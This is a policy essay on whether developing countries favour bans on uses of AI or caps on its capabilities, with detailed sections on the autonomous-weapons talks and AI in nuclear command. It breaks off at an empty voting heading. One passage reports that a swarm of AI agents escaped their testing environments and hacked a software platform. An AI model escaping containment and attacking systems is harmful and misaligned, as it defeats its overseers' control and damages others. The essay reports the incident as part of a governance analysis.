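# Banning uses of AI or capping its capabilities: which appeals to developing countries

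## Use bans, capability caps and what developing countries ask of AI rules

Governments, scientists and campaigners have proposed many prohibitions on artificial intelligence (AI). Some would ban a particular use, such as letting a machine choose whom to kill. Others would ban building systems above some level of ability, such as superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Advocates call both kinds red lines, meaning prohibitions that are meant to hold in all circumstances and that states either agree among themselves or write into law.

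A common claim is that developing countries like bans on uses of AI and distrust limits on its abilities. The reasoning is that a government without autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) gives up little by banning them, while a limit on ability can look like a way for rich countries to keep a useful technology to themselves. Votes, laws, signed texts and surveys can show whether governments and publics respond that way, but testing the claim first requires clear names for the rules and some care about which countries it covers.

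### Three kinds of prohibition

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by nine members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, divides red lines into unacceptable uses, which are limits on people, and unacceptable behaviours, which are limits on the system itself, whoever gives the order. The paper's example of a limit on use is the restriction on AI-based video surveillance in the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. Its example of a limit on behaviour is that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) must not spy through a webcam, even if that would help with a legitimate request. A government would normally punish a forbidden use after the fact, as it punishes other human conduct, but to prevent a forbidden behaviour it may also have to set design requirements before release.

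*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the policy site OECD.AI, makes the same division and is more specific about who is responsible. Bans on uses apply to those who deploy and operate AI, while bans on behaviours limit how AI is designed and require developers to show in advance, with high confidence, that their systems will comply.

A use ban forbids people or institutions from using AI for a specified purpose, however capable the system is. A behaviour ban forbids an AI system from ever taking a specified action, no matter who asks.

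Neither article has a category for ability as such, so a third term is needed. A capability cap forbids building or releasing systems above a stated level of ability, or above a stand-in for it. The usual stand-in is training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, because regulators can measure it more easily than ability. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of measured ability that triggers a duty such as testing or consultation, without necessarily forbidding anything. At the Seoul AI summit of 2024, for instance, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying risk thresholds that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, may cross only with effective mitigation.

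Four examples show how the sorting works.

| Proposed rule | Kind | Whom it binds | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Use ban | Nuclear-armed governments | AI of any ability, for other purposes |
| No undisclosed impersonation of a human | Use ban or behaviour ban, depending on the wording | The impersonator, or the developer | AI conversation that discloses what it is |
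| No self-replication without permission | Behaviour ban | Developers | AI of any ability that provably will not copy itself |
| No training run above a set amount of compute | Capability cap | Developers | Every model below the limit |

The clearest example of a use ban is a rule against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which would apply however capable the AI was. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that only people should ever decide to use a nuclear weapon, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

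Impersonation appears on both OECD.AI lists. The use ban covers directing a system to mimic a particular person, because this enables fraud. Under the behaviour ban, a system must never claim to be human. The first applies to the fraudster and the second to the company that built the chatbot, so the wording of a law affects whom it binds.

The difficulty with a ban on self-replication is its scope. The World Economic Forum version only prohibits AI systems from autonomously creating copies of themselves. The OECD.AI article also covers systems that improve themselves without human approval. That addition affects how developers make models more capable, which brings the rule somewhat closer to a capability cap.

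In their appeal to developing countries, behaviour bans belong with capability caps rather than use bans, because they limit what developers may build. How tightly they would do so depends on the burden of proof. According to the OECD.AI article, developers of many systems based on large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay behind a red line, because the inner workings are too opaque and people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A developer who cannot supply the proof has to redesign the system. Taken literally, this requirement would keep many of today's models off the market everywhere. A hospital in Nairobi with no interest in the forbidden behaviour would be unable to use them, much as it would under a capability cap.

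The grouping is not perfect. It fits self-replication well but impersonation badly, because a rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is a chatbot costs its developer very little and looks more like consumer protection. A behaviour ban would also allow an extremely capable system that was provably well behaved, which a cap would block.

### The access agenda

Developing countries are the low- and middle-income countries, most of which belong to the Group of 77, the coalition through which they negotiate at the United Nations. Some members are high-income by the World Bank's measure, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay, which spoke for the Group in July 2026. Many writers use "Global South" for roughly the same set of countries. China usually speaks alongside the Group, but Chinese firms build some of the world's most advanced AI models, so its position is poor evidence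 of what Kenya or Bolivia wants.

Developing countries most often ask for access to AI models, chips, data and skills, and for the ability to run them and adapt them to local languages and needs. Access dominated the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 states, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The endorsers recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable. They also took note of a charter on spreading those resources, a shared collection of successful applications and a network of scientific institutions, all of them voluntary. The declaration contains no prohibitions. On security, it mentions industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policy frameworks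 "that enable innovation".

That silence is weak evidence about developing countries in particular. Both the United States and China endorsed the text, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported, and a nonbinding declaration that both can sign is unlikely to forbid much. India's decision as host to build the summit around who gets to use AI is more informative.

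The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is better evidence because developing countries spoke there for themselves. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, and delegations from 163 countries came, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The subject was new to many of them. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, told reporters that Guterres had once mentioned more than 100 countries that until recently had no involvement at all in AI affairs.

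Uruguay delivered the joint statement of the Group of 77 (2026) and China. AI, it told the meeting, is "first and foremost, a development issue". The Group set out four areas for work:

- capacity-building as a permanent part of international cooperation, with technology transfer and fair access to data and digital infrastructure
- voluntary financing for that capacity-building
- a Dialogue that leads to practical partnerships as well as speeches
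- better coordination among UN bodies

It also insisted on "policy space", the freedom of each government to choose its own rules and priorities. On safety, the Group called transparency, accountability and human oversight essential, and added that countries need concrete support to put such principles into practice. It neither requested nor opposed bans on uses of AI or caps on its capabilities. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, so these positions don't show where the Group stands on autonomous weapons.

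The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation run by developing countries, made seven requests in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It wanted governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource, set up a proposed Global Fund on AI and make technology transfer mandatory. It also asked for the promotion of open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, for "interoperability, not uniformity" in regulation, and for a real part in setting safety standards and evaluation methods.

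Some of these requests could conflict with a capability cap or a strict behaviour ban. A cap would restrict which models developers may release openly, and a developer can hardly guarantee the behaviour of a model that anyone can retrain. A single worldwide cap also conflicts with the preference for varied national rules, but so does a worldwide use ban, so this objection doesn't separate the two families of rules as clearly as the common claim implies. An organisation that asks to help write safety standards is also plainly not against having them.

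Guterres's opening speech covered both limits on AI and support for developing countries. The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* lists his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. His red lines included human rights and the rule that in justice, healthcare and policing "machines can inform, but humans must decide". He wanted international law to ban lethal autonomous weapons. For frontier systems he asked for common baselines and common ways to verify risks, which are much weaker measures than a cap. He called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" compared with private spending on AI infrastructure, and promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power.

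Written submissions to the Dialogue also suggest that governments had different priorities from other groups. Among the groups that sent in more than 1,500 submissions beforehand, only governments put capacity-building first, and most others put safety first (Davison, 2026, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*). The figures do not separate rich governments from poor ones, but they are a reason not to assume that a ministry shares the priorities of researchers and civil society groups in its own country. Afterwards, the co-chairs listed the points on which they saw views converging. The first, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, includes the condition that countries build "capacity, not access alone". A government may be able to rent a foreign chatbot and still be unable to test, adapt or regulate it.

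The tone was sharper by September, when leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America voiced growing concern at UN meetings, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that poorer states must be more than "mere users" of what others design, and should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for harm. Rahman also noted that 128 delegations had raised AI that year, compared with only five delegations four years earlier.

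Wagner was complaining about who writes the rules, not arguing for fewer of them. The United States resisted more bluntly that week. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts.

### Differences among developing countries

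The joint statement conceals a lot of disagreement among countries with very unequal means. *AI and the Global South*, a South Centre research paper (Danish, 2026), argues that the basic obstacle for most of these countries is a lack of the infrastructure, skills and institutions needed to gain from AI. They risk a dependent role as suppliers of data and cheap labour. According to figures Danish cites from the UN's telecommunications agency, 94 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23 percent in low-income countries. Closing the gap by 2030 would cost between 2.6 and 2.8 trillion dollars. Governments that adopt AI too fast take on risks they cannot assess, but those that wait may lose the gains. Danish therefore recommends flexible rules that each country fits to its own needs, combining broad law with rules for particular industries.

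Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, go further and reject the idea of a single bloc. Writing from Fudan University in Shanghai, they compare countries by capability (infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions) and by what each government wants from AI policy, and arrive at four types:

- Most members of the African Union put development first.
- The Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN try to balance competing sets of rules.
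- India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia seek technological and regulatory autonomy.
- Pacific and Caribbean island states work mainly through frameworks that regional and international bodies supply.

These groups differ widely. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6 percent of the number in the United States, while India has a huge domestic market and its own digital public infrastructure to bargain with. Cai and Guan expect loose cooperation on particular issues, and their examples are affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services, none of which involves a prohibition. The typology is broad, and some of its groups are regional organisations whose members differ a good deal (ASEAN includes both Singapore and Laos), but it is still a useful warning against treating one government's vote as the view of the Global South.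 A cap on training compute would directly affect India's ambitions, while in a country where most people are offline its effects would come late and through foreign suppliers, if at all.

### Five questions for comparing bans

If capacity and interest vary this much, the label on a ban may matter less than its particular consequences. Five questions bring those out.

1. Who gives something up?
2. Is the harm already felt at home?
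3. Does the government itself want the tool?
4. Does the rule limit what a country may buy or build?
5. Is anything offered in return?

Each suggests why a government might favor or oppose a ban. These explanations are hypotheses, and the record of votes and laws may contradict them.

A ban is easy to support when the burden falls on others. Most developing countries have no nuclear weapons and no company at the frontier of AI, so at first sight a ban on letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons and a cap on the largest training runs would both restrict other countries. If that were the only consideration, a cap ought to be popular, contrary to the common claim. The exceptions would be India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and India or the United Arab Emirates if a cap covered the models they hope to build.

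Governments probably act sooner on harm that their own citizens complain about. At the Geneva press conference, according to the United Nations transcript, General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock cited India's reaction to Grok, a chatbot that could undress women and girls in photographs; the feature was soon gone. Losing control of a frontier system has seemed a more distant worry, which should favour use bans over capability caps, but it may not stay distant. The Center on International Cooperation describes how, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Reuters linked the concern of developing-country leaders in September to several such breaches.

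A use ban is much less appealing to a government that practises the banned use or plans to. An interior ministry may want face recognition, and an army may want cheap drones that find their own targets. Such a government could easily object more to a ban on surveillance than to a cap on models that nobody in the country is going to train. Use bans could therefore repel governments they are supposed to attract, and the other half of the common claim would fail.

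Caps look most vulnerable when they limit what countries can buy and build. Diplomats from poorer countries have long complained of "technology denial", meaning that rules presented as security measures keep useful technology from them. The IMF estimates, in figures carried by Dunya News, that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions. A ceiling far above what a clinic or a tax office needs would take away little that these countries now use. A low ceiling, or one that regulators enforce by restricting chips and cloud services, would affect buyers as well as builders. In the long run, caps could help or hurt these countries. A pause in the most advanced development gives followers time to catch up, but a licensing system that admits only the existing laboratories would give their lead legal protection.

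Money, technology transfer or computing power could make a capability cap acceptable to a government that would otherwise see it as a way to deny the country technology. The computing power could come from shared regional pools of AI chips, which participants proposed at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A use ban should require less in return, because it leaves the technology available for everything else. The offer has to be believable, though, and in July Baerbock could not yet give a figure for the Global Fund. Cai and Guan observe that getting developing countries to sign is not difficult, and a signature given in exchange for computing power is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the ban itself.

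## Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other arms. The talks have produced a long record of votes and statements, so they are a good first test of the common claim about use bans. A large majority of states, most of them developing countries, want a binding treaty. A few developing countries with their own arms industries do not, and under the Convention's rules a single objecting state can block an agreement.

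### What the treaty would prohibit and what it would regulate

On 4 September 2026 the Convention's expert group, which is open to all 128 parties, agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. Le Poidevin (2026) explained in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that the group's task was to agree on a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had developed the elements through a series of drafts. The December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems [GGE on LAWS], 2025), sets out the full design. It covers any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or the system only damages objects.

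The draft would prohibit four things:

- using autonomous weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, strike indiscriminately or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war
- using an autonomous weapon when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires
- aiming autonomous weapons at civilians or civilian objects
- making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law, apart from a minimum for training and countermeasures

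All other autonomous weapons would stay legal under certain conditions, mainly "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should limit the types of target, the length and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out alone. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, be able to deactivate it in time, and keep it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

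A government that accepts the four bans gives up very little that it can lawfully do now. Armies already may not attack civilians or use weapons that cannot distinguish them from soldiers, and the UN General Assembly reaffirmed in 2025 that nobody may use a weapon incapable of complying with humanitarian law. Most of the new burden comes from the conditions, many of which the draft words as things states "should" do.

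The draft also doesn't clearly forbid machines from choosing a person to kill, which is what most people imagine a ban on killer robots would do. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for that prohibition in a working paper for the final session (ICRC (2026)), covering systems designed or used to target people directly. It also wanted to restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would rule out attacks on a farmhouse that soldiers had occupied.

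The September text is weaker than the December draft. Brazil, Cuba, Mexico and Panama all welcomed it as a basis for negotiation but listed omissions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, held the following week. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, meaning the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a weapon did and why. It also complained that the group had diluted the prohibitions and failed to recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba regretted the loss of ethical considerations. France was more satisfied, but noted that the text had also lost limits on a system's power to alter its own mission. Austria blamed a few delegations that had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

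On the last day, the chair recorded that the definition in the September text depends on what a system "is capable of doing", regardless of its purpose or primary function, as another United Nations transcript shows. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose. Ability therefore determines which weapons the rules cover, although the rules themselves mostly restrict how armies use them. Of the three kinds of prohibition, this is still mainly a ban on use, but the part on manufacture and stockpiling goes further, and a maker cannot avoid the rules by describing a weapon as something else.

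### Regional declarations and votes

Developing countries were organising in favour of a treaty well before the experts finished. In February 2023 governments from across Latin America and the Caribbean met in Costa Rica and issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community adopted its own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September, and West African states issued the Freetown Communiqué after a conference in Sierra Leone in April 2024. Few of the governments behind these texts make advanced weapons, so they had little to lose from a ban, and many had good reason to want one because they face armed groups or gangs that might one day buy such weapons.

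Support then grew inside the Convention. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Angola, Mozambique and Nigeria joined that November, along with Hungary, according to *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty. In March 2026 the African Group, which speaks for the Convention's African members, declared its support for a binding instrument. By September, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, and 70 of them were parties to the Convention, a majority of its members, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring arm. The same report counts 130 states that have at some point supported a binding instrument in general. The 76 states had endorsed versions of the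 text that predate the cuts of the final week.

Support is even broader in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. In plenary votes on the subject, 152 states were in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The 2025 vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). More than half of that resolution's 21 original sponsors were developing countries, including Brazil, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Tonga. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted again, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

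Small changes in these totals mean little, because committee votes come first and usually draw fewer delegations. In 2024 the committee count was 161, and the plenary total was higher partly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes.

In the first roll call, in December 2023, Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. The abstainers included China, Iran, Madagascar, Niger, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Several of these governments have large armies, are fighting wars at home or buy many weapons from abroad, though Madagascar doesn't fit that description.

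A vote for such a resolution is a modest commitment. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that the 2025 text called on the Convention's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", and a government could agree to that while doubting that it would ever sign a treaty. Governments' requests in Geneva are better evidence. The table gives ten governments' positions in September 2026, taken from the two transcripts.

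| Country | What it wanted next | Its particular concern |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Negotiation of a binding protocol | Delay without end |
| Mexico | Negotiation of prohibitions and regulations | Weak wording on traceability and bias |
| Cuba | Negotiation of a new protocol | Loss of ethical considerations |
| Panama | Negotiation of a new protocol | Ten more years of the same talks |
| Colombia | A negotiating mandate | Keeping the work inside the Convention |
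| Philippines | A negotiating mandate | Great powers dominating the discussion |
| South Africa | A clear negotiating mandate | Rival talks outside the Convention |
| Peru | An ambitious mandate with broad support | Keeping the agreement already reached |
| India | More deliberation | Harm to research and peaceful uses |
| Türkiye | No binding instrument | Freedom for research and industry |

Eight of the ten wanted to move on from discussion, although Peru was more open to compromise than the others. Panama was so impatient with discussion that it proposed cutting any purely deliberative group to five days of meetings.

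### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the elements. Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

Russia blocked the opening of the conference on the first morning over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates spent the whole week in informal session without an agreed agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave this account in an interview with Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

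The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol to the Convention by 2028. A group of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. By midweek, 98 states were on record in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

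Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the closed meetings that came next.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify existing law |
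| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. The Convention is already a framework, with five protocols attached. Russia's head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia rejected the 2:00 text because it included the word "negotiate" and referred to prohibitions and restrictions, and an hour and a half later both had been removed from the text.

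The parties will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and its rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Negotiators insisted that this was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. It was a defeat for Brazil, Mexico and Panama, which had asked for a treaty within a year and got two more years of talks with no promise of one.

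### How consensus weakened the text

The Convention's members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a proposal. The General Assembly decides by majority vote, which allowed the resolution to pass by 164 votes to six.

A veto can block agreement, but it doesn't fully explain why the majority kept giving ground. The majority also had more to lose than Russia if the conference ended with no decision. The expert group's mandate was due to expire at the end of 2026, which would have left supporters of a treaty with no process inside the Convention. Russia would have lost almost nothing. It had told the September meeting that existing humanitarian law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that the weapons could even reduce harm in war. Because it was content with existing law, it could wait while the others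 lowered their demands. Russia made no concessions in return, because each weaker text became the starting point for the next objection.

The rule had already worked this way in September, when the experts needed unanimity to adopt their report and got it by dropping the paragraphs that Brazil and Cuba wanted. It will apply again in 2028, because the mandate calls for an instrument agreed "by consensus".

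Consensus does have an advantage, because a veto is one way to keep the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks. Singapore argued in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without them. The United States praised the September report for its definition and its paragraphs on human judgment, and it could have left a process that outvoted it. The drawback is that the text cannot include any obligation that the major military powers reject.

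Supporters could instead negotiate outside the Convention, as a coalition of willing states did in the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to do the same for autonomous weapons. Whether they will depends on what the next two years produce. Løvold already thinks that states serious about binding rules will have to work outside the Convention.

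Developing countries disagree more about where to negotiate a treaty than about the treaty itself. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them, saying separate forums would deepen divisions. India also opposes parallel sets of rules. Brazil called the Convention the best path but said the goal could not wait indefinitely. The choice of forum also affects who gets a seat, since about a third of UN members, many of them small or poor states, have never joined the Convention. Talks in New York brought all states into the discussion for the first time in 2025, following a decision reported in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

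A treaty negotiated elsewhere could have stronger terms, but it would bind only the states that joined. If the main producers didn't join, it would mostly restrict countries that have no autonomous weapons. The cluster munitions ban has some influence on countries outside it, through stigma and pressure on suppliers. Similar influence might be worth having for autonomous weapons, though it's much less than Brazil asked for.

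### Countries that make, buy or face armed drones

Kiribati and Costa Rica, which has no army, would clearly lose little from a ban on autonomous weapons. This is less obvious for governments that build drones, buy them or are within range of them, yet the common claim rests on the assumption that developing countries in general would lose little.

India told the September meeting that states live in "different security realities". It wanted to endorse the experts' elements, allow enough time for further deliberation, and use the group to let governments compare how they apply the agreed principles at home. It also said that any framework must not obstruct legitimate research or peaceful uses, and that nobody should stigmatise emerging technologies. India's complaint about a use ban resembles the one poorer countries make about capability caps, that they are being denied technology.

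Türkiye, which has a clear industrial interest as a major exporter of armed drones, went further. It is a borderline case as a developing country, since it belongs to NATO and not to the Group of 77. It agreed to the September text only on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations and should never become a step towards a binding instrument. It did not want "control and human judgment" to be read as a demand for constant human control during an operation. It also refused to accept any duty to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

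Pakistan is an exception. It has its own drones and borders a much larger rival, India, and the two attacked each other with drones over several days in May 2025. Yet Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013 and was among the five delegations that spoke most at the expert group's March 2026 session. On the second day of the Review Conference, it told delegates that they faced "one defining decision that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Pakistan may support a ban because it expects India to win a race in military AI and would gain more from restraining India than it would lose by restraining itself. If so, a government's position depends both on whether it has such weapons and on whether it thinks it would have an advantage without a ban.

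Even states without arms industries might regret giving up autonomous weapons. Drones have made tanks, armoured carriers and helicopters largely obsolete at the front in Ukraine, according to New York Times reporting that Deen cites. An army that could never afford an air force might be able to afford a few thousand drones, and autonomy would make them more useful where an enemy jams the radio link to the pilot. The low price also helps militias. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argued for a treaty partly because of the risk that these weapons will soon be widely accessible.

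Civilians in Sudan are suffering heavily from armed drones, but this treaty might do little to help them. Deen quotes a UN report that drone attacks over one weekend in November 2026 killed at least 19 people, ten of them children, in Darfur and North Kordofan. A Sudanese official put the death toll of one attack in October at more than 150. These reports do not indicate that the drones chose their own targets. A drone that a person steers onto a clinic is outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, and attacking the clinic is already a crime. A treaty might keep the next generation of such weapons out of the war, but it would not remove the drones already in use there.

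The current text would place few direct limits even on India and Türkiye. Both could keep building remotely piloted drones, and autonomous ones that met the conditions. Their resistance to such a mild text suggests that they are thinking about what might follow, such as a binding version, an amendment along the lines the Red Cross wants, or inspectors asking for source code. The Red Cross version would limit them considerably more, because it would rule out autonomous weapons that target soldiers.

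The December draft offers developing countries no fund, no technology transfer and no promise of access to civilian AI, yet most of them supported the process. That fits the idea that developing countries need less compensation to accept a use ban than a cap, although governments may also be more willing to support a treaty that Russia and the United States are likely to block.

### The dual-use objection

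Another objection to use bans is that they are hard to verify. An army might buy a thousand small drones, each with a camera, a processor and software that recognises vehicles. These are ordinary remote-controlled weapons if a pilot approves every strike, but a different setting or a software update would let them select and attack targets alone. An inspector who opened one up might find nothing to show which way it was being used, and much of the hardware is also in drones that survey crops or inspect power lines. A country that kept the ban might not discover that its neighbour had broken it until a war had started. Stricter enforcement would make things worse for developing countries if it meant controls on cameras, chips and civilian drones.

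Under the chair's ruling on capability, the definition covers whatever a system can do, so a government can't exempt a weapon by claiming that it normally flies in manual mode. But checking compliance then means checking software, which is easy to hide and quick to change.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that most rules of war work without inspection beforehand. No one inspects an artillery unit in peacetime to check that it will spare hospitals. Investigators look at what happened afterward, and courts or armies hold commanders responsible. The Convention's own 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a close precedent. It bans lasers designed specifically to blind people permanently, lets armies use lasers to measure range and guide bombs, and has no inspectors. The comparison is imperfect because blinding lasers never became important in war, so they were easier to give up. The protocol also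 depends on a weapon's design, which is somewhat easier to establish than what its software can do.

The December draft was written with this kind of enforcement in mind. It calls for a responsible chain of command, legal reviews before deployment, limits on area and duration, and internal investigation of incidents. These duties produce orders, test results and logs, which investigators can examine whatever the hardware looks like. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution recognises that emerging technologies "hold great promise for the advancement of human welfare", and the draft would not stop a farmer in Kenya or a hospital in Rwanda from flying a civilian drone.

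This reply answers the fear of technology controls well, but the fear of cheating less so. Logs are useful only if someone keeps them and hands them over. The September text no longer mentions traceability, Türkiye has ruled out sharing source code, and the United States has proposed only voluntary exchanges about national practice. A country without its own forensic laboratories would have to rely on others to show that the drone that hit its soldiers had selected them autonomously.

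## AI in nuclear launch decisions

Drones that choose their own targets are cheap enough that many governments might one day want them, but only nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. If those nine promised never to let AI decide on a launch, every other country would be a little safer and would lose no technology that it uses or hopes to buy. The proposal therefore tests how developing countries respond to a use ban when only other countries have to give something up.

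### What the rule would forbid

Nuclear-armed governments manage their nuclear weapons through a system of command, control and communications. Satellites and radars detect incoming missiles, and analysts judge whether an alarm is real. Secure links carry their assessment to a leader, who decides whether to launch, and carry any launch order to the crews. AI could help at any of these steps. Most proposals would forbid only handing the launch decision to a machine. An air force could still use AI to filter radar signals, sort intelligence or keep the communications network running.

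That line is harder to hold in a crisis. Suppose a warning system reports an attack with 97 percent confidence and a president has eight minutes to respond. The president still decides, but almost entirely on information from software. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists several risks, including hallucinated outputs, intrusion by outsiders, "automation biases" and less time to think. Guterres seemed to mean the whole system when he called the integration of AI with nuclear command "a recipe for catastrophe" in November 2026, as Xinhua reported.

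The narrow version of the rule has support from the two leading AI powers. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not cover early warning or intelligence, define human control, provide for reporting or inspection, or involve the other seven nuclear-armed states. It is a political affirmation, so either government could abandon it without breaking a treaty.

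France and the United Kingdom have described their own policy more broadly, as human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" covers the steps before a decision, although "involvement" is loose enough to allow a lot of AI in them.

### Mexico's resolution

Mexico took the subject to the General Assembly, beginning consultations in July 2025 and introducing a draft resolution that October in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it as main sponsors. Ten more countries signed on: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. All of the sixteen except Austria, Ireland and Malta are in Latin America, Africa, Asia or the Pacific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia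 Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, this was the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks.

The text makes three requests, each of them to apply until states have eliminated nuclear weapons altogether:

- The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that no command system with AI in it will start a nuclear launch decision on its own. It also asks them to tell relevant forums voluntarily how they put this into practice.
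- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty members.

The first request covers the whole command system, so it goes further than the US–China statement. It would still allow AI anywhere in that system as long as people keep control and oversight. "Demands" is a strong verb for a body whose resolutions on such matters are not binding.

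Mexico softened the draft to win votes. Egypt supported the final text but regretted that it had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back" (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025, automatic transcript). Switzerland welcomed the narrower focus but thought the text did not explain what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular.

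### How states voted

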